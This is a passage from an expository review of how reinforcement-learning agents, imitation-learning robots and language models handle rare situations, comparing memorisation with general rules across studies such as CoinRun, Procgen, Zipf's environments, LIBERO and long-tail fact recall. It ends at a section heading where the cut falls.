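In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect good objects and avoid harmful ones in sets of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 grid mazes. The best agents reached the maximum reward in training with every number of mazes, but their results in new mazes varied widely, and agents trained on only ten mazes did badly.

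One experiment tested how much an agent could memorise by randomly flipping the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes, so that the same kind of object could be good in one maze and harmful in another. The signs in each maze then stayed fixed. If the chance of a flip is one half, the agent cannot learn a general rule for which objects to collect, so it can only get a high training score by memorising individual mazes. Agents with small training sets still came close to the maximum score. Agents trained on 10,000 of the hardest mazes still scored clearly better than an untrained agent would.

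Zhang and colleagues found that agents could still overfit when the game sometimes repeated their previous action or started them in random positions, so adding randomness did not reliably prevent or reveal overfitting. Randomly repeating actions, which defeated the Brute, exposes an agent that has memorised a list of moves, but an agent that has memorised its levels can still pass this test.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many training levels an agent needs to succeed on new ones. In their game CoinRun, a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. With 100 training levels, the better of two networks solved 99% of them but only 67% of new ones. With 4,000 it solved 98% of the training levels and 96% of new ones, and with 16,000 about 98% of both. The gap between the two success rates estimates the average memorisation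 score, which therefore fell from about 0.33 to almost zero. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, the gap closed only at about 128,000 training levels.

All the CoinRun agents trained for the same number of steps, so agents with more training levels visited each one less often. An agent with an unlimited supply of levels went through about two million. Over that many episodes, each level would come up about 20,000 times in a set of 100 but only about 125 times in a set of 16,000. The agent trained on 16,000 levels still learned a rule that worked on both those levels and new ones. An agent can therefore handle a rare level without memorising it, provided many other levels have the same kind of solution.

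In a harder version of the game, with several coins scattered across platforms, the change from memorising solutions to learning a skill that works across levels also appears in the training scores. Near-perfect play scores about 20 per level.

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
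| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

As the number of training levels increased, the training score fell at first, as expected if memorising each level was becoming harder. It then rose along with the score on new levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of levels acting as a curriculum, since agents trained on more levels are more likely to learn skills that help across the training set.

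Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen, where closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Every episode began on the first level, and an agent had to finish each level to reach the next, so it rarely got past the 20th. The agents became competent on the early levels, but when the levels came in random order, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

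The fixed order also made experience very uneven, since the agents met the first level in every episode and later levels less and less often. The agents memorised the common situations because there were so few of them, although according to the account's first claim they should have learned general rules from them.

Training on more levels does not help every agent. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained agents to play Super Mario Bros. on 100 to 50,000 generated levels. An agent that earned extra reward for collecting coins won 20% of new levels after training on 100 levels and 86% after training on 50,000. An agent that earned extra reward for killing enemies peaked at 82% with 10,000 levels and fell to 68% with 50,000. Total training time was fixed, so agents with more levels had less practice on each, and Arimura and colleagues suggest that the riskier style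 of play needed more. They counted a level as won if any of ten attempts succeeded, so the success rate for single attempts would be lower. They also did not measure how varied the levels were, and an agent could learn less from 50,000 similar levels than from 1,000 varied ones.

An agent's score on new levels is easier to interpret when compared with the score from random play. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured this random baseline for eight Procgen games, with 200 training levels each. In Heist, a game of keys and locks, long training raised the return on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but the return on new levels remained no better than random. This suggests that the agent had memorised the training levels.

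The way an agent picks its actions can also affect its test results, so an agent that has learned something useful may appear to have learned nothing. In Miner, agents that chose actions at random according to their policy's probabilities earned five times as much on new levels as random play. When the same agents always took the most probable action, they did worse than random play. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action can keep repeating a failing move, whereas choosing at random would eventually get it out.

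### Atari games made easier

Except in the fixed-order test, each agent in these experiments practised all its levels roughly equally. Atari agents usually train on one game that barely changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) edited the memory of running games, mostly to make them easier, to test what such agents had learned. For example, in their version of Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped.

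About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and an altered version. Average scores were higher in the altered version for 13 of the games and noticeably lower only for Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Agents trained with six common algorithms mostly did worse in the altered games. The most robust agents, trained with a policy-gradient method called IMPALA, still lost more than half of their performance in 10 of the 15 games, although their average across a larger set of altered games was above an expert human's score on the originals.

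In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can place its own paddle by watching the opponent instead of the ball. Earlier work had found that agents do this. Delfosse and colleagues therefore made the opponent stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent, which makes the opponent's position misleading. An agent that still relies on it is applying a rule that works only in the common situation, when the opponent behaves as usual.

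For the other games, lower scores alone do not show whether agents fell back on familiar behaviour or had no useful response. The altered games were also entirely new to the agents, so the results measure generalisation to new situations, not performance in situations that an agent has met a few times. They do show that after 200 million frames of practice in one common situation, an agent can end up with a rule that depends on incidental details, even when it trained with randomly repeated actions. Unlike people, these agents started with no knowledge from outside the game.

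### Three environments with a long tail

To study rare situations directly, Chan and colleagues built three environments in which they controlled how often each situation came up: Zipf's Playroom, which contains the lifting task described earlier, Zipf's Labyrinth and Zipf's Gridworld. They trained three agents under each condition and reported the median one. They tested it on the training distribution, on all situations equally and on the rarest fifth. These are the results for their baseline agent, which used IMPALA:

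| Environment | What varies | α | Training distribution | All equally | Rarest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | 50 objects | 3 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Playroom, putting | 50 objects | 2 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Labyrinth | 30 tasks | 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Labyrinth, order reversed | 30 tasks | 1 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Gridworld | 20 maps with 20 objects each | 2 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

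The Labyrinth figures are relative to human performance, and the others are success rates. The training figure for putting covers only the ten most common objects.

In the lifting task, agents trained with three algorithms scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the training distribution. Picking one of the three objects at random would succeed a third of the time, so the baseline's 0.59 on the ten rarest objects is what an agent would score if it reliably recognised about four in ten of them and guessed on the rest. The baseline scored only slightly higher on all 50 objects, so it also often failed on objects well outside the rarest ten. R2D2, a temporal-difference method that learns from a replay buffer, scored 0.57 on all objects and 0.51 on the rarest.

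When an agent lifts a rare object correctly, it probably combines a general lifting skill with a memorised object name. Lifting works in much the same way for most objects, but practice with a cup does not teach the agent which object the word "duck" refers to. The agent has to memorise this from its few encounters with the duck, unless it can work it out by elimination.

Some of the agent's failures in the rare-object test may come from relying on elimination, a rule that worked in ordinary rooms, although Chan and colleagues did not test for this. Nearly every training room contained the most common object, often alongside another familiar one, so when the instruction had an unfamiliar name, the agent could succeed by lifting the object it did not recognise. This rule would fail in the rare-object test, where all three objects came from the rarest ten.

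The test also could not show whether the agent fell back on the most common object, because that object was never in the room. Testing with one rare target and two common objects would address both problems. An agent that relied on elimination would succeed in this test but fail among three rare objects, and an agent that fell back on common behaviour would lift a common object.

The putting task provides better evidence of generalisation. An agent choosing at random among three objects and two destinations would succeed about one time in six. The baseline succeeded 49% of the time with the rarest objects, although it had never practised putting them anywhere. It must have learned a general skill with common objects and applied it to objects it had only practised lifting. That skill is a correct shared rule, but the agent applied it unreliably and may have relied on stored names to identify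 the objects.

### Rare tasks in the Labyrinth

The Labyrinth consists of 30 existing tasks in a three-dimensional world, such as finding hidden goals, following instructions and playing laser tag. Performance on the six rarest tasks seems no worse than average, at 0.32 compared with 0.31 when all tasks are weighted equally. But the tasks differ in difficulty, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity.

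A better comparison uses the second set of agents, which Chan and colleagues trained with the order of task frequency reversed. The six rarest tasks in the original order all involve exploration, and the agent scored 0.32 on them. In the reversed order, these tasks made up 61% of training, and the average score across all tasks, weighted by frequency, was 0.45. The six most common tasks in the original order show a similar difference. When they made up 61% of training, the weighted average across all tasks was 0.55, but agents scored 0.35 on these six when they were rare.

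Rarity therefore probably lowered performance on both groups of tasks. The evidence is rough, because the weighted averages include other tasks and scores vary a lot between tasks. The effect may be milder here because the distribution is less skewed than in the other environments.

### When a stored route would be enough

The Gridworld is the best test of whether agents memorise rare situations. Each of its 20 maps has nine rooms and 20 objects. A picture in the corner of the agent's view shows which object to find, and touching any other object ends the episode without a reward. The starting point and the objects' positions never change within a map, so the agent could succeed by storing a sequence of moves for each map and target. It could also learn a general rule, such as searching for the object that matches the picture.

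Both maps and targets follow a Zipfian distribution. The rare test uses the four rarest targets on each of the four rarest maps, which makes 16 pairs. Together, the four rarest maps appear in about 0.74% of episodes. If the exponent for targets is also 2, the 16 pairs make up 0.0074 × 0.0074 ≈ 0.000055 of all episodes, or about one in 18,000.

The baseline agent succeeded with 69% of all pairs, weighted equally, but only 24% of the rarest. R2D2 succeeded with 35% and 18% respectively. Both agents could have stored 16 routes, so they failed to memorise as well as to generalise. This contradicts the idea that deep reinforcement-learning agents deal with rare situations by memorising them, because the agents had neither a memorised nor a general solution that worked for most of the rarest pairs.

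The agents may have had too little practice with the rarest pairs to learn them. The baseline agent had made at least two million updates, each on at least one sequence of 128 steps, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. It therefore saw at least 2.5 million episodes. At that minimum, about 140 episodes would have involved the rarest pairs, or roughly nine for each pair. The real number is probably much higher, since an update usually draws on many sequences. But an agent that touched an object at random would pick the right one only about one time in 20, so it would learn little from many of its early visits. Chan and colleagues note that performance might have kept improving slowly with more training.

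The 24% success rate could also mean either that the agent had stored about four of the 16 routes or that it sometimes found the target with a general search rule. Training another agent without those pairs would help distinguish these explanations. The failures would suggest fallback if the agent tended to walk to the most common target on the map, or a lack of competence if it touched wrong objects indiscriminately.

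### Reinforcement learning and supervised learning compared

A reinforcement-learning agent partly determines its own experience, so it might learn less about rare objects than a classifier that receives the correct answers. Chan and colleagues tested this in a simpler version of the Playroom, where the agent faces two objects and must approach the one named in the instruction. They also trained a classifier, with the same kind of network for processing images and words, to predict from the first image whether the named object was on the left or right.

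| Learner | Training distribution | All objects equally | Rarest objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning agent | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Supervised classifier | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The two also learned at almost the same speed. On the rarest objects, both did only a little better than chance. Either answer counted as correct when the two objects were identical, so guessing would score about 0.55 if the experimenters drew the two objects independently from the rarest ten.

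A skewed distribution was enough to produce similar results without reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning alone is not to blame for the failures in the Playroom. Chan and colleagues suggest that the agent may have done no worse because it sees each object from many distances and angles as it moves, which could make up for its more uneven experience.

However, the comparison involves an easy choice. An agent that knows nothing about an object still approaches the right one about half the time, so it gets frequent rewards to learn from. In the Gridworld, an agent first has to find a route of many steps, and it gets no reward for touching the wrong object. A supervised learner given the correct moves could have a much larger advantage there. Training one on the same maps and targets, at the same frequencies, would show how much of the Gridworld failure comes from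 learning by trial and error.

### Robots that learn by imitation

Two robot studies from 2026 examine more closely what a policy does when it fails at a rare task. Their robots learn by imitation, which means that the network learns to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations and receives no reward. The studies therefore cannot show the effects of exploration, but they show how a skewed set of examples affects a policy that has to act over many steps.

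Both studies used LIBERO-Core-LT, a set of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. The most common task has 46 demonstrations and the rarest has five. A more even set, used for comparison, has between 38 and 47 demonstrations of each task. Both studies trained MiniVLA, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements and had already been trained on 90 other tasks. The table gives success rates on seven of the ten tasks, first for training on the even set and then for training on the skewed one.

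| Task | Demonstrations | *Beyond the Majority* | *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl beside plate, onto plate | 46 → 46 | 78.9% → 56.7% | 56.6% → 68.4% |
| Ketchup into basket | 42 → 15 | 67.8% → 56.7% | 50.3% → 55.2% |
| Plate to front of stove | 39 → 9 | 28.9% → 25.6% | 58.5% → 40.5% |
| Bowl onto cabinet | 47 → 8 | 52.2% → 0.0% | 54.6% → 36.7% |
| Cream cheese into bowl | 39 → 7 | 41.1% → 2.2% | 48.3% → 10.5% |
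| Wine bottle onto cabinet | 45 → 6 | 30.0% → 4.4% | 56.4% → 38.1% |
| Wine bottle onto rack | 38 → 5 | 11.1% → 0.0% | 26.2% → 0.0% |

On the five tasks with five to nine demonstrations, average success fell from 33% to 6% in *Beyond the Majority* and from 49% to 25% in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*. The policy never succeeded at the rarest task in either study. The drop varied by task. In the second study, the robot still put the wine bottle on the cabinet in 38% of attempts when trained on six demonstrations, but its success with the cream cheese fell to about 10% with seven.

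The studies' results differ for the most common task, which has the same 46 demonstrations in both sets. Success rose from 57% to 68% in one study and fell from 79% to 57% in the other. Having fewer demonstrations of other tasks could reduce interference with the common one, but it could also give the policy less training in shared skills such as grasping. The second study emphasises interference more, but the effect on common tasks is unsettled because the two studies got opposite results with the same model and the same numbers of demonstrations.

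*Beyond the Majority* also recorded the stage at which attempts at the seven rarer tasks failed. After training on the skewed set, the robot was about four times as likely to fail before reaching the object, but only 1.6 times as likely to fail after reaching it. When the instruction was to put the bowl on the cabinet, failures to reach the bowl rose from 10% to 93%. The three most common tasks all involve picking up a black bowl, so the robot had plenty of practice with bowls but did not apply it here. It had not learned a rule for approaching the named object that worked across tasks.

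### First movements towards the common object

A robot that misses the right object may be moving aimlessly or heading for one it has practised with more often. The second study tested this with two objects placed symmetrically to the left and right of a container. Both tasks had the same starting position and required the same kind of movement, and the robot could tell which object to pick up only from the instruction. The researchers kept the number of demonstrations for one object fixed and reduced the number for the other, so the common task had 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as many as the rare one.

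They then gave the policy the rare instruction and compared the probabilities it assigned to moving in each direction:

bias = P(towards common object) / (P(towards common object) + P(towards rare object))

A value of 0.5 means the policy favours neither direction. As the rare task's share of demonstrations fell, the bias increased and the robot first moved towards the common object in a larger proportion of attempts. Hiding the parts of the image most relevant to the instruction increased the bias further.

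When the researchers swapped which object was common, the preferred direction reversed, so the robot still erred towards the common object. This is strong evidence that it was falling back on common behaviour. Its movement was usable, but for the wrong task. The experiment does not prove that every failure in the ten-task benchmark has the same cause, since those tasks differ in their objects, scenes and movements. Checking the cause in the task with the wine bottle and the rack, for example, would require recording which object the robot approached first.

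It is harder to tell whether the robot's successes on rare tasks depend on stored answers. Finding out would require training the policy without any demonstrations of the task, which neither study did. The network had already trained on 90 other tasks, so it might succeed at some of the ten rare tasks without any new demonstrations.

Rare surroundings can also affect performance on a common task. In another experiment, the instruction was always to put a green block into a box, but the surrounding objects differed. The most common scene had 50 demonstrations and the rarest had five. Success generally fell as the scenes became rarer, both in simulation and on a real robot. The scenes also differed in complexity, which could account for part of the decline.

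### Separating scarcity from imbalance

In both the two-object experiment and the ten-task benchmark, scarcity and imbalance increase together, so either or both could explain the failures on rare tasks.

An experiment with four policies could separate the two:

| Policy | Rare-task demonstrations | Common-task demonstrations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 to 1 |
| B | 5 | 100 | 1 to 20 |
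| C | 50 | 50 | 1 to 1 |
| D | 50 | 1,000 | 1 to 20 |

Policies A and B have the same five demonstrations of the rare task, so any difference in how they respond to the rare instruction would come from the additional training on the common one. Policies B and D have the same ratio of common to rare demonstrations, so a difference between them would come from the amount of data. Every demonstration should come up equally often in training, so that A and B get the same number of training steps on the rare task. The experimenters should also repeat the comparison with different sets of five demonstrations, because a single set might be unusually helpful or unhelpful.

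If B moved towards the common object much more often than A, the imbalance itself would be harmful. If A and B both failed but D succeeded, the main problem would be a shortage of demonstrations. The additional common demonstrations could also help B by teaching it to grasp and carry objects in general. B would then do better than A on the rare task despite the imbalance.

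## Rare facts and rare task forms in language models

A language-based agent is a language model that carries out tasks over several steps, for example by searching websites or writing and running code. Before it earns any reward, the model learns to predict text in which a few facts and tasks come up constantly and most come up seldom. An agent writing a program with a little-used software library may therefore get the name of a function wrong, and the program will then fail even if the agent's plan is sound.

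For language models, the situations to count are facts, such as the city where Dante was born, and forms of a task, such as decoding a message in which every letter has moved 12 places along the alphabet.

### Accuracy and the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of quiz questions. They treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

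People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on those with few.

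This comparison gives a rough memorisation score for facts. The score was high for common facts and close to zero for rare ones, which the model mostly got wrong even when it had trained on the relevant documents. The model had memorised common facts and failed to learn most rare ones, whereas under the account, it should learn rules for common cases and memorise answers for rare ones. No rule connects a poet's name to a birthplace, so the model can learn the birthplace only by memorising it.

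*NanoKnow* (2026) repeated the count on an open collection of web pages. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers were frequent in the collection as on those whose answers were rare.

### Rare facts in newer models

Newer models store far more, but rarity still affects them. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 according to whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the scores roughly followed

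score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is the logistic function. By this formula, a model ten times as large would do equally well on a topic with about 1,600 times fewer papers. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation. The number of papers is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears in the training text, which the researchers could not inspect.

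Across all 24 topics, the scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study, had almost no correlation with the number of papers on the topic, because most of its references were correct whatever the topic. Even so, it scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million papers, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

Some of the small models repeated common material. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same well-known book with different years.

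The effect also depends on what researchers measure. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the accuracy of longer texts by GPT-5 at 0.74–0.88 for popular subjects and 0.50–0.63 for rare ones. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 47% of the known facts about popular subjects and 34% of those about obscure ones, but 62% of its statements about popular subjects were correct, compared with 69% for obscure ones. A model can stay accurate on an obscure subject by saying less about it.

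A model can also recall a rare fact only partially. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on rare facts that sources describe differently. The three strongest models recalled at least one verified answer more than 97% of the time, but even the best open-weight model recalled all the accounts in only 52% of cases.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

A model that gets a rare fact wrong may never have stored it, or may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished these two causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. The questions covered the fact in both directions, such as where the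 band Oasis first played and which band first played at that club.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. When it answered immediately, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. When it wrote out intermediate reasoning first, these figures rose to about 96% and 83%, and the gap shrank from 21 to 12.5 percentage points.

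Even with thinking, the model could not reliably recall about 16% of the rare facts although it had stored them, while only 5.5% had not been stored. Most of its failures on rare facts were therefore failures of recall, in which the model had memorised the fact but could use it reliably only in contexts like those in training. Such a fact counts as stored if the unit is the original passage, but as a failure if the unit is a question that an agent might need to answer.

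Missing knowledge is a bigger problem for small models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Missing knowledge may also be a bigger problem for facts rarer than those in this test, since even a little-read Wikipedia page covers a relatively prominent subject.

### Facts seen once

A language model would be likely to make some false statements even if it remembered its training data perfectly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 statements about people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about someone who appears only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further questions from the same source will be about people who never appeared in training. A model that always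 answers has to guess these birthdays, and will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It therefore gets about 20% of all questions wrong, which is roughly the share of training statements about people who appeared only once.

The formal result assumes error-free training data and exactly one way to write each answer. Each question also has a single correct answer, picked at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

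error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are singletons, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It takes all responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/m and compares how often the model produces them with how often they occur in real text.

With s = 20%, m = 364 and δ = 0, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million. With only 1,000 examples, the correction terms exceed s, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the rough argument still applies.

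A model can avoid the bound by answering "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question, but it would then be badly calibrated, because real text often contains answers to such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that training on text alone tends to make δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can teach a model to decline, but most tests give no credit for declining, so they reward guessing. On a set of long-tail questions in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro never declined and got 18.6% wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined 14.7% and got 16.7% wrong.

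These guesses come from missing knowledge, and thinking is less likely to help with them than with failed recall. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, models designed to think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not stored. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that such reasoning models made up more about non-existent terms and entities than other models did. Giving them more room to think did not make this worse, so the amount of thinking does not explain the difference.

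The statistical argument does not cover every false statement about a rare subject. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that the argument does not explain why models invent paper titles, because few titles are likely to be missing from the training text. The false references that Smith and colleagues found must therefore have other causes, such as limited capacity or failed recall.

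### Uncommon forms of a familiar task

Models can also fail when a familiar task takes an uncommon form, even though the procedure is the same. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in online text as a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same message was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

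GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31. A model that had learned a general procedure would have done both correctly.

The probability of the answer mattered too. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ciphers when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. It also counted 29 letters as 30, a form of fallback to a number that appears more often in text. Unusual input text had a smaller effect.

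Reasoning models have removed much of this weakness. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. Rare versions of tasks were harder only in more demanding tests, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

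o1 was still less accurate when the answer was improbable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more intermediate text when the answer was improbable. In two of the five kinds of task, it wrote far more for the rare version than for the common one, although it was almost equally accurate on both.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) points out that every shift in a shift cipher requires the same abilities, so a model that can decode one should be able to decode the others. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating general instructions for a task. On shift ciphers, these instructions helped most with uncommon shifts and also improved weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini. They may have helped because they explained what to do when a letter moves past the end of the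 alphabet. This suggests that the models could carry out the steps but did not reliably choose them on their own.

### Familiar puzzles with changed answers

Altered puzzles test more directly whether a model falls back on the familiar answer, because that answer is now wrong. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with small edits. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and all of them end up maroon.

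For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also rewrote the trivial version with a new setting, such as football fans who change teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Original, all 97 | Trivial, all 97 | Trivial, 64 puzzles | Trivial and reworded, same 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 | 20 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 77 | 49 | 55 | 63 |
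| DeepSeek R1 | 88 | 60 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 87 | 60 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 63 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 88 | 74 | 75 | 80 |

Accuracy on the trivial versions fell by 56 points for GPT-4o, by 27 to 31 points for three of the reasoning models, and by 13 points for o3. Reasoning does not fully explain the smaller drops, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 29 points with thinking turned off. Every model did better on the reworded versions, so the familiar wording was part of the problem, though o3's five-point gain amounts to only about three puzzles.

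In 20 of the 97 trivial puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to that of the original puzzle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same kind of error in tests of eleven models on 149 variations of 25 classic puzzles.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered versions, while people got 50.5% and 80.5%. In 90.8% of their errors on altered versions, the models answered as if there were a trick.

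Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised each riddle by giving them the first 40% of it and asking them to continue. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised, but less likely to answer its altered version correctly. This is good evidence that memorising the common version led models to fall back on it when given the altered one.

None of the models in this test used extended thinking, so the test doesn't show how much thinking would have helped. Thinking may also lead a model back to the familiar answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example that uses the rabbit-breeding puzzle, whose usual answer is the Fibonacci sequence. When the puzzle was changed to make the rabbits permanently infertile, a model without reasoning correctly concluded that their number would stay the same. A reasoning model decided that the infertility must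 be temporary and gave the usual answer.

### Faster memorising of rare sequences

In the simple learner described earlier, which has separate weights for each situation, a rare situation takes as many visits to learn as a common one. But Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that rarer sequences took fewer encounters to learn.

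They trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 ones and zeros. The frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1, and a sequence counted as memorised once the network predicted 90% of its digits correctly. Random sequences follow no rule, so the network could only memorise them. In networks with 12 layers, the number of presentations needed for the sequence of rank k was roughly proportional to

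1/k^0.7

The sequence of rank 1,000 therefore needed only about 1/126 as many presentations to be memorised as the most common one. Although it came up a thousandth as often, memorising it took only about eight times as many training steps, instead of 1,000 times as many.

This happened because the networks got better at memorising as training went on, and rare sequences were mostly presented later. If the number of presentations falls as 1/k^α, the amount a network stores per step must grow with training time t as t^β, where β = α/(1 − α). For α = 0.7, β is about 2.3.

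To test this, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new random ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen at the start, and the largest one-layer networks memorised some of the new sequences after one presentation. The speed-up must have come from earlier training, since the new sequences had nothing in common with the old ones.

The networks forgot the original sequences after the switch. They partly recovered them when the layers that process each position separately were given back their old weights, while the attention layers, which combine information across positions, kept their new ones. The networks had apparently acquired a general skill of memorising, in which the attention layers had learned a reusable way to represent any sequence and the other layers stored the particular ones.

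Rare sequences still took longer to memorise, and the number that a network could hold grew in proportion to its size. A 12-layer network with a million parameters could memorise about 10,000 of the 100,000 sequences, mostly the more common ones. The speed-up also depended on when a sequence appeared in training. A sequence that appeared only a few times at the start would not have benefited from it.

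### Wrong answers stored on top of a rule

A model can memorise exceptions to a rule it has learned. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on four-digit additions and gave 5% of the 40,000 training examples wrong answers. Over about the first 4,000 steps, the network learned to add, and it gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled examples even though it had seen only wrong answers to them. Later it memorised the wrong answers, while staying almost perfectly accurate on new additions.

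The network still computed the correct result even when it had memorised a wrong answer. Du and colleagues converted the activity in its third layer into a prediction for the first digit of the answer. On the mislabelled examples, the prediction was the correct digit about half the time and the memorised wrong digit about a tenth of the time. In the fourth and last layer, the memorised digit replaced the correct one almost every time.

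A second task showed that the stored answers depended on these intermediate results. The network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", which required it to identify first the mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. When the researchers removed the information about the intermediate person from the network's activity, the network also became worse at producing the wrong answers it had memorised, even though it could in principle have memorised them without identifying that person.

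The wrong answers are memorised by any definition, since the network would not give them if it had not been trained on them. But a high memorisation score does not show that the network lacks a rule for the case. Du and colleagues suggest this may explain why small changes to a question can disrupt a memorised answer, so that the model instead gives the answer it computed by the rule.

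## Reinforcement learning of language-based agents

A language model that has learned from text can then practise tasks and learn from reward. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model receives an instruction to buy a certain product, types searches, clicks on links, and earns more reward the better its purchase fits the instruction. This kind of training can involve rare tasks, which seldom come up, and rare solutions, which the model seldom tries even when the task is common.

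### Learning from a group of attempts

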